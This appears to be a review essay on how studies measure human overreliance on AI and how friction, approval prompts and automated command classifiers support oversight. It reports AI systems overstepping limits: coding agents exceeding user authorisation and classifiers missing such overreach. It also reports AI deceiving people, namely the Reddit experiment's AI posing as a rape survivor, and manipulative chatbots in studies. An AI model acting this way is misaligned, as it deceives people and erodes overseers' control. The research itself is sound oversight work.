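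Most of the results fit the explanation that a warning helps when people can act on it immediately. Participants who read that the AI could be wrong about the tissue could look at the cells, and those choosing a hotel could compare prices and ratings. People who told a flattering chatbot about a quarrel had only their own side of the story to check its answers against. Recchia and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, but their questions were so hard that even long research did not protect them.

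Research on misinformation gives this explanation some support. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation. The training helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they also received a prompt to think about accuracy.

However, the explanation comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. It also does not easily explain why the general warning failed when Vicente and Matute repeated their experiment with images that were just as easy to check. A direct test would give everyone the same warning and vary how easily they could check the AI's suggestions. The test would also need an AI that is usually right, to show whether warned people reject its good suggestions along with the bad ones.

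## How can a study measure AI influence if informing participants weakens it?

Researchers have to expose people to errors or steering to test whether they catch or resist them, but telling participants beforehand puts them on their guard. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's policy experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions moved half as far towards its position as people who hadn't.

If researchers told all participants that the study measures AI influence, they would be studying forewarned people, and few people get such a warning before they open a chatbot. Telling nobody comes closer to everyday behaviour, but participants then agree to take part without knowing what matters most about the study, and they may leave with false beliefs that the researchers gave them.

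The same conflict arises inside the interface, because anything that encourages checking also reduces the influence under study. Tao and colleagues found that students accepted 41% of flawed suggestions when they had to give reasons and 65% when they didn't. If the researchers had asked every student for reasons, to learn why students accept flawed suggestions, they would have seen only the lower rate. A button for reporting manipulative messages may also reduce influence, since it implies that there are some to report.

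Smith and colleagues took some care to avoid such hints when they tested DISARM, the interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics. Participants rated their beliefs at the start and then answered other questions, so that the ratings would be less fresh in their minds when the chat began. But some of these questions asked how much they trusted AI, which may itself have been a hint. In a trial run with 12 people, the chatbot was often so pushy that participants recognised its intent without help, so the team made it subtler for the main experiment.

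### When some participants guess the purpose

Even if researchers say nothing, some participants may work out what a study is about, and this dilutes the result. Let *U* be the average shift among people who suspect nothing, *I* the average shift among informed people, and *s* the share of participants who guess. Then

measured shift = (1 − *s*) · *U* + *s* · *I*

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a shift of 12.6 points without disclosure and 6.3 with it. If half the participants in a similar study guessed its purpose, the researchers would measure 0.5 × 12.6 + 0.5 × 6.3 = 9.45 points. They would underestimate the chatbot's influence on unsuspecting people by a quarter.

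Guessing distorts the comparison between groups more. The informed group still shifts by 6.3 points, so the disclosure appears to prevent a shift of only about 3.2 points, half its real effect. Researchers also need four times as many participants to detect an effect half as large with the same reliability.

| Share who guess | Measured shift without disclosure | Apparent effect of disclosure | Participants needed |
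|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.6 | 6.3 | – |
| 25% | 11.0 | 4.7 | 1.8 times as many |
| 50% | 9.5 | 3.2 | 4 times as many |
| 75% | 7.9 | 1.6 | 16 times as many |

The calculation assumes that people who guess react as strongly as people who have read the instructions. A hunch probably affects people less than a card quoting the instructions word for word, so the real dilution may be smaller. The calculation also assumes that guessing is unrelated to how persuadable someone is, but sceptical people may both guess more often and be swayed less.

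The last assumption is that nobody in the original control group had guessed the chatbot's aim. This is doubtful because everyone in the experiment had read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. If a fifth of the control group had guessed the aim and reacted as informed people do, the rest must have shifted by an average of (12.6 − 0.2 × 6.3) ÷ 0.8, or about 14.2 points.

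When *U* and *I* are equal, guessing changes nothing and the dilemma largely disappears. Warnings about biased autocomplete didn't reduce its effect on opinions, so researchers who study that effect could probably warn everyone without weakening it much. But they can only learn this by first comparing warned people with unwarned ones, and the result may not hold for the next study, as the mixed results of the tissue-image warning show.

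Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, reviewed 14 studies that compared suspicious and unsuspecting participants in conformity experiments. These experiments test whether people give in to social pressure, and almost all of them involve deception. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten of the studies and did not conform more in any. The differences were medium to large.

Most of these researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had been suspicious, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. Independent-minded people may be more suspicious to begin with, and someone who resisted the group may like to think they noticed the deception.

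Eight other studies avoid some of this difficulty because the researchers told participants something about the experiment or the deception beforehand. The results were mixed. Participants who heard only that some experiments involve deception mostly behaved like everyone else, but those who were told the purpose in detail, or that the researchers would deceive them, often behaved differently. Much of this evidence dates from the 1960s and 1970s and wasn't tested with chatbots, but it suggests that researchers can disclose more in advance than they might fear.

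### Withholding information and stating falsehoods

According to Hertwig and Ortmann, psychologists and economists broadly agree that giving participants false information is deception, but that not telling them about the hypothesis or the other experimental groups is not. Opinions differ on whether it is deceptive to exploit what people naturally assume, for example that they are not in an experiment unless someone tells them.

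A single study can both withhold information from participants and mislead them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr withheld the chatbot's instructions from the control group. They also presented the chat as campaign outreach, although they were running the chatbot themselves, which is closer to making a false statement.

Researchers who study how people use AI often go further and simulate the AI itself. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes experiments in which participants see answers that researchers prepared by hand. One is the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who simulated the AI to control what mistakes it made and how often.

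Collins argues that language models have weakened the technical excuse for not using a real AI, since researchers can now get a working one for almost any task, though they lose some control over its errors. Tao and colleagues compromised by asking a real model to write flawed suggestions, so the students judged real AI text and the researchers still knew where the flaws were.

Economists effectively ban false statements in their laboratory experiments because they see participants' trust as a shared resource that one researcher can use up for everyone. An incident during a mock jury study illustrates their concern. One of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure, and three of the other five later said they had wondered whether it was staged. The only person who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course.

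Collins has the same worry about online platforms, where some people take part in studies all day and may repeatedly learn afterwards that researchers misled them. Experiments on overreliance recruit heavily from these platforms. If their participants have learned to expect a trick, the share who guess may be high before a study begins.

Psychologists' rules are more permissive. The American Psychological Association's 2002 ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Hertwig and Ortmann doubt that researchers treat deception as a last resort. Of the 117 studies that one leading social psychology journal published in 2002, 63 involved deception. Hertwig and Ortmann also object that the code leaves the first judgment about whether deception is justified to the researcher, who stands to gain from a convenient design.

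The recruitment platform Prolific has its own rules for studies that use deception, which it defines to include withholding information. According to its policy in *What are deception studies?*, researchers may invite only people who have said in advance that they are comfortable with deception. Participants can't tell beforehand which studies involve it. Researchers must explain the true purpose at the end, and depending on the study, participants may get another chance to withdraw their data.

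This arrangement gives people a real choice without revealing the purpose of any particular study. It may also affect the results, because participants have all told the platform that they don't mind deception. They therefore know it is possible, and they may differ from people who said no.

### The dispute over the Reddit experiment

A University of Zurich team tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to be studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost four million members where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Members award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds.

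The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), argues that most earlier experiments took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew researchers were observing them. On the forum, users had real disagreements and publicly awarded a "delta" to comments that changed their minds. The AI replied to 1,061 posts. Some replies used only the post. Others also drew on the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had inferred from their posting history. A third type imitated comments that had earned deltas.

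About 17% of the basic replies, 18% of the personalised ones and 9% of the imitations earned a delta, compared with 3% of comments by humans. The team reports that no member raised concerns that an AI had written its comments.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it ended. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but defended the study. They said that members had asked for arguments against their views, that a researcher had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, and that the subject was important to society. They also argued that disclosing that an AI had written the comments "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The university's ethics commission called the risks minimal and said suppressing the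 results would be disproportionate.

In April 2025, the moderators objected in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the AI had pretended to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They said that the researchers had switched from the value-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission. The moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members.

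Other critics objected to the lack of consent and the harm to the forum. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members could still trust that they weren't talking to bots. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that research participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about even small risks.

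The researchers had a point about measurement, because a downloaded copy of the forum can show which arguments won people over in the past, but not whether a new one would have changed a particular person's mind. Paid participants who know they are in a study may well behave differently from people arguing about something they care about.

Their claim that disclosure was unfeasible is weaker, because it combines two problems. Labelled comments would still have broken the forum's rules, but that is a reason to ask for permission or run the study elsewhere. An experiment can test whether a label would have made the comments less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. They caution that their own null result may not apply where people, as on Reddit, don't already know they are reading AI text.

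The invented identities are harder to defend on any grounds. Readers would have discounted a survivor's story if they had known a model made it up. Because the researchers concealed this, they measured the combined persuasive effect of the false testimony and the arguments, and nobody can separate the two from the delta rates alone.

The experiment also shows that secrecy doesn't guarantee an accurate measurement. The researchers discarded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If some kinds of reply made people more likely to delete their posts, the published rates are misleading. The team also didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. People choose which posts to answer, so the gap between 3% and 17% partly reflects how they chose.

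The university's ethics committee had reviewed the experiment as one of four studies in a project on reducing political polarisation, according to The Washington Post (2025). In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. The spokesperson added that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed the recommendations.

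The lead researcher of the Reddit study received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter scrutiny and said it would coordinate with communities before future experiments. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, calls the study unethical but defends experiments that researchers conduct openly.

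### Designs that ease the conflict

One open approach is to randomise which participants learn the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this, so they could report the chatbot's effect on both informed and uninformed people. They showed the disclosures through the survey software and kept the group assignments off the server that ran the chatbot, so the chatbot could not adapt to a participant's group. Between 6% and 8% of participants in each group dropped out, so differences in who stayed are unlikely to explain the smaller shift in the informed group.

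Randomising reduces the number of people researchers leave uninformed during the study, but not to zero. In this experiment, 1,003 of the 1,500 participants learned about the chatbot's instructions only in the debriefing at the end.

Researchers can also give everyone a general notice and save the details for later. In Tao and colleagues' study, students saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes, but their instructors didn't otherwise prompt them to be critical. Students who didn't have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions, so there was plenty of overreliance to measure. Because every student saw the notice, nobody knows how much more there would have been without it.

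The order of questions after the task matters too. The DISARM experiment is a useful example:

1. Participants rated the belief they had discussed with the chatbot again, and their confidence in it.
2. They said in their own words whether their opinion had changed, and why.
3. They rated the chatbot and its advice.
4. They said what they thought the chatbot had been trying to achieve.
5. They read a partial debriefing, which revealed the chatbot's manipulative instructions and its hidden aim.
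6. They rated the advice again, and then AI assistants in general.
7. They read a full explanation of the study.

The belief rating comes before any question that might hint at manipulation. The question about the chatbot's aim has to come before the debriefing, because afterwards people can easily convince themselves they knew all along. Smith and colleagues treated the answers as exploratory and did not adjust for them in their main analysis. Counting the people without DISARM who guessed the aim would give an estimate of *s* in the dilution formula, though probably a low one, since some people don't admit to being suspicious.

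Researchers can report how many people guessed in each group and show the results with and without them. Dropping everyone who guessed would be a mistake because it would undo the random assignment. People with DISARM had seen notices about manipulation, so most of them should have guessed, and the few left to compare with the other group would be unusually inattentive.

Repeating questions after the debriefing shows how much people's judgments depended on not knowing about the manipulation. Ratings of the advice fell in both groups. On three of the five questions, they fell further among people without DISARM, most of whom were hearing about the manipulation for the first time.

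Both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less at the end of the study than at the start. Smith and colleagues measured this trust only before the chat and after the partial debriefing, so they can't say whether the chat or the debriefing lowered it. The lower trust may be a mistaken belief caused by the study, because a chatbot instructed to manipulate people is poor evidence about ordinary assistants.

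People without DISARM moved about 15 points towards a view that the researchers had chosen because it was harmful. Smith and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the original belief again after the debriefing, so it isn't clear whether their views moved back. The experiments on biased autocomplete give some reason for concern, since debriefing participants there did not reverse the change in their attitudes.

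A debriefing that reveals only the aim may therefore be too little, because participants also need to know which claims were false. This is simple when everyone saw the same errors. An instructor who runs an exercise like Tao and colleagues' can tell the class that one of the theories was made up. It is much harder with a chatbot, because conversations differ and one standard text can't correct them all. Researchers could check each transcript for false claims, or limit the chatbot to statements they have verified. Repeating the belief rating at the end would show whether the correction worked.

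### Long series, frequent errors and high expectations

Participants can behave unnaturally even if they suspect nothing. Many experiments on overreliance ask for 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, which may wear people out. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this by having 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose the occupation of each person described, with the help of an AI. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, in random order, with one wrong suggestion in each block.

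Overreliance rose as the experiment went on. For people who did everything in one session without explanations, the fitted trend rose by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last, while the time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. A study that reports only the average over 50 decisions combines people's fairly attentive early decisions with the much faster ones they make about a quarter of an hour later.

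Fatigue is one possible cause, but people may also come to trust an AI as they gain experience with it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had some participants do one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. The breaks made no clear difference to overall overreliance, but this wasn't a good test of fatigue because participants found the many short sessions annoying, and 47 people in four groups are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

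Many researchers shorten the series by making the AI wrong more often. Showing each participant ten wrong suggestions takes 200 suggestions if the AI is right 95% of the time, but only 20 if it is right half the time. But people who see errors that often may become warier than they would with a good product, which would make the experiment underestimate overreliance.

Recruiting more people avoids both problems but costs more. If a thousand participants each judge 20 suggestions, one of which is wrong, they have a thousand chances in total to catch an error. To get those chances, the researchers have to pay for 20,000 judgments, ten times as many as they would need if half the suggestions were wrong.

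The accuracy that researchers announce also matters. In Rastogi and colleagues' anchoring experiment, participants learned that the AI was 85% accurate. The researchers had selected practice cases to match that figure, but Collins points out that only 58.3% of the suggestions in the main part were right, so participants who relied on the 85% figure would have overestimated the AI's accuracy there.

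Collins objects that trusting an AI isn't a bias when people have good reason to trust it. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how strongly people anchor on AI suggestions in general. It applies less to the finding that extra time helped, provided that participants had the same false impression however much time they had.

Calling something an AI can raise expectations even if researchers describe it unfavourably. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, asked 64 people to identify which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. For half of the trials, participants believed that an AI was adjusting the task to their performance and stress, although the study used no AI.

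Some participants had read that the system improved performance and was reliable. Others had read that it made performance worse, increased stress and was risky to use. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and both did slightly better when they thought it was on. A statistical model of their responses suggests they took in information faster. Kloft and colleagues found the same optimistic expectations in an online study of 95 people.

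This is a placebo effect, in which people's expectations produce the benefit. The participants had no suggestions to accept or reject, so the experiment doesn't measure overreliance. But it does affect how to interpret studies that compare people with and without an AI, such as Shaw and Nave's. Some of the difference between the groups may come from believing that help is available, and a discouraging description of the AI may not remove that belief.

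Medical researchers control for expectations by giving the comparison group a dummy pill. The equivalent in AI studies is a sham AI, which requires deceiving participants. Kloft and colleagues used one, then revealed the truth and asked for consent again. Researchers who only want to compare interface designs can do so without deception by giving every group the same working AI and varying the design around it, so that all participants start with much the same expectations.

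## Do these designs survive everyday use?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, and participants risked at most a small bonus. At work, people may see the same system's suggestions thousands of times. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

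Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Someone who reads a program's first warning in full may dismiss the fiftieth without reading it. Wang and Baiocchi measure habituation by comparing people who have used a tool all along with people who are using it for the first time on the same day. The tool's total effect on that day is then

total effect = first-use effect + habituation effect

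The same calculation applies to a confirmation step. Suppose the step improves accuracy by 8 percentage points when people first use it, but habituation removes 6 of those points within a month. An experienced user then gains 2 points, though a one-hour experiment would show a gain of 8. Wang and Baiocchi propose separating the initial gain from the loss due to habituation by running trials in which different people start and stop using the tool at different times.

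### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, provide the largest records of how people check an AI at work. Many show a permission prompt before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts.

That figure doesn't show how many users read the prompts. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a user who catches every harmful command still approves 99.9% of them. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it examines (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The requests differ between the two products, but a reviewer can clearly check requests properly and still approve nearly all of them.

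The 97% also leaves out people who have stopped seeing prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and about half of command-line users have written rules that automatically approve some commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch.

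Planting an error is a better way to test attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This looks like habituation, though the test has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random time. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The company also published the result to support replacing most prompts with automated checks.

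Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses usage logs to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

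Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The logs are consistent with this, but they don't record how closely anyone was watching. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The change may also partly reflect who stayed, since people who disliked working this way may have given up long before their 750th session.

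Developers' own accounts are similar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

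The volunteers were describing their own behavior, and some probably overstated their care. Still, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which means many people already save their attention for risky actions. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired.

Careful users can also miss problems if the prompt doesn't tell them what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompting them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Since people seldom report the problems they prevented, these counts can't show how often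 review succeeds.

### Alerts in hospitals and clinics

In medicine, software often comments on a decision a clinician has already made, such as when a doctor orders a drug and an alert warns that it may interact with another. Dismissing the alert means rejecting the software's advice, so here habituation causes underreliance. Medical researchers call any dismissed alert an "override", whether or not the alert was right, so their override rates cannot be compared with the override rate used so far, which counts only wrong suggestions.

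Clinicians dismiss most alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which they dismissed 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites a dismissal rate of 86.3% for drug-allergy alerts, which rose over time.

Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described a habit of dismissing alerts without reading them. One would read an alert the first time it appeared and afterwards remember only that it wasn't relevant. Another compared clearing alerts to whack-a-mole. Some had broken the habit after changing roles or making an error.

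But clinicians are right to dismiss many alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to make an exception. One hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant, so a clinician could have dismissed that share without making a mistake.

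People can have good reason to dismiss alerts more often over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss each additional alert. But the alerts also appeared for repeat prescriptions, when the clinician might already know that the patient tolerated the drug.

Clinicians seem to pay more attention to systems that raise fewer alerts. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a machine-learning system called MedGuard flagged about 10,000 of 438,596 prescriptions (2.28%), and clinicians accepted 57% of its alerts. The study cites dismissal rates of 46% to 96% for older, rule-based systems. It had no comparison group, so the difference could also come from the hospital or the type of alert.

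Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a forcing design in ordinary clinic visits. The tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its traffic-light display. Green requires no action, yellow gives advice, and red requires the clinician to review the problem before continuing.

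Michigan Public (2026) reported one case in which the tool prompted a clinical officer named Njeri to listen to an infant's heart. She heard a whoosh that she said she would have missed "on any other day", and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

OpenAI reports that clinicians using AI Consult, a tool that runs on its model, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in a study of 39,849 visits. A later randomised trial followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics for about twelve weeks. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had used it, but patients' health did not measurably improve. According to the medical publisher epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

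Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's high-severity alerts and judged more than 90% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians' responses to the others would measure overreliance directly, which patient outcomes and average error rates can't do. Averages over the whole trial also can't show whether clinicians still read red alerts as carefully in the twelfth week as in the first.

### Interrupting only when it matters

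If frequent prompts wear out people's attention, designers can try to interrupt only when a mistake seems likely or costly. This is called selective friction. By the effort account described earlier, an interruption is worthwhile if

*r* · *d* · *L* > *c*

Here *r*, the predicted chance that this suggestion is wrong, replaces the AI's average error rate. As before, *d* is the chance of catching the mistake, *L* is the loss, and *c* is the cost of checking.

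Suppose a prompt takes 10 seconds to read and a bad command would destroy five hours of work. If users catch half of the bad commands they see, the prompt is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad command is above about 0.11%, but if they catch only 5%, that chance has to be above 1.1%. Needless prompts waste time, and by lowering *d* they also make the necessary prompts less useful.

A system can use the type of action to estimate how much harm a mistake could do, since deleting a database is riskier than reading a file. OpenAI lets Codex work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and requires review for riskier actions outside it. A system can also use the person's record. Communications of the ACM describes a system from Buçinca's group at Harvard that uses probe questions to estimate how much a user relies on the AI and adjusts its interventions accordingly.

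In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), Collins, Chen and colleagues tested a simple design based on users' expertise. 100 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could press a button to see a language model's answer. One group first took a five-question quiz on each topic. If they beat the model's average on a topic, they saw a second button for that topic, with a reminder of both scores and a question about whether they really wanted to see the AI's prediction.

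People in this group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. But they also looked less often in biology, where no one had scored well enough to get the second button. Collins and colleagues suggest that reminders of the model's weakness in one topic made people doubt it in others. In biology, that doubt could lead people to ignore help they needed.

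Five questions are also too few to identify an expert. Someone who can answer 60% of the questions on a topic has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four out of five right, and the reminder would then put their score at 8 out of 10 or higher. Fewer clicks do not prove that overreliance fell, because the researchers did not record people's answers before they saw the model's choice.

Even well-targeted prompts may not make people more discerning. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

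| How the assistant asked for permission | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18 | 40% |
| When an AI reviewer escalated the action | 10 | 46% |
| According to the user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 67% |

The AI reviewer escalated only ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones. People who saw this far shorter list still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. People who wrote standing rules could have blocked whole categories in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then usually said yes.

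Some of these approvals were reasonable. More than 80% of people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, so Yan's experiment can't show whether fewer prompts would keep people attentive over a month.

### When the predictor is wrong

Selective friction depends on a system that can recognise risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that reviews an agent's commands. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of real cases where the agent overstepped. Adding a slower second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

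The table applies those rates to an invented workload of 10,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous.

| | Safe commands flagged | Dangerous commands flagged | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Fast filter and second check | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

If the software showed users every command the fast filter flagged, only about one in 92 prompts would concern a real danger, and users would soon learn to expect false alarms. With the second check, about one in six prompts would concern a real danger, but more dangerous commands would go through without a prompt. Users who had come to depend on the prompts would have no reason to look for those commands, much like the students in the flight simulator who missed events the computer failed to announce.

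The miss rate is uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overstepping to test. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" code, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

Companies have gone further than selective friction and given most of these decisions to the classifier. Anthropic made automated review the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. OpenAI's Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions, 720 of which would previously have required the user's approval. Their automated reviewer rejected seven, and only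 three led to a question for the user.

Automated review may well prevent more harm than approval prompts that nobody reads, but it doesn't get people to check. Anthropic calls the switch from manual approval "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automated review for all of his own coding but returns to manual approval when the work affects other teams.

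### The pressure to remove friction

When a company adds a checking step, it immediately slows work and annoys users, while the errors it prevents are hard to see. Anthropic advertises that business customers who adopted automated review submit about 25% more code changes, though those customers chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway. The maker of the coding tool Cursor similarly advertises that only about 7% of chats in its automated mode lead to an interruption.

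Users add to the pressure to remove these designs. Buçinca and colleagues reported that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, although some of the differences were small. When users of coding agents can avoid permission prompts, they switch them off or write rules that allow almost anything. Removing a prompt that drives users to these workarounds can improve safety as well as benefit the product commercially.

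*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a long plan. Experienced users approve more automatically and interrupt more often, but this doesn't settle the matter because no log records how many mistakes they miss.

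### Dependence and learning modes

Developers have written policies on how far their assistants should encourage dependence. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently to someone who wants to improve their own skills. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. These policies describe intended behaviour and don't show whether users check the assistants' answers.

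Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also offer learning modes, which respond to students with questions and hints before giving a full answer. In the best-known test of this approach, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practice mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A purpose-built GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had not used AI.

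Other studies have found that people do worse after losing access to AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people. Participants who lost access after 10 to 15 minutes then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true. A chatbot improved their accuracy by about 21 points while they used it, but their accuracy on new items without it declined over that time.

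People can't reliably catch errors in work they no longer know how to do. For example, a design that has people answer before they see the AI's suggestion protects them less as their accuracy without the AI falls.

Tools that only ask questions might leave people with a better habit. In *Stop Writing for Me* (2026), actors kept written reflections with an AI that asked questions but did not write for them. After losing access to it, they reported that they still recalled its style of questioning or asked themselves similar questions, with an average rating of 4.87 out of 7. That is only a little above the midpoint, and these self-reports don't measure how well the actors checked anything.

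### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

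The article doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch. A company could try to satisfy the awareness requirement with training or a notice, but the experiments on warnings suggest that awareness alone often changes little. Testing overseers with deliberately planted errors, and repeating the test after several months of ordinary work, would show whether they were still checking.
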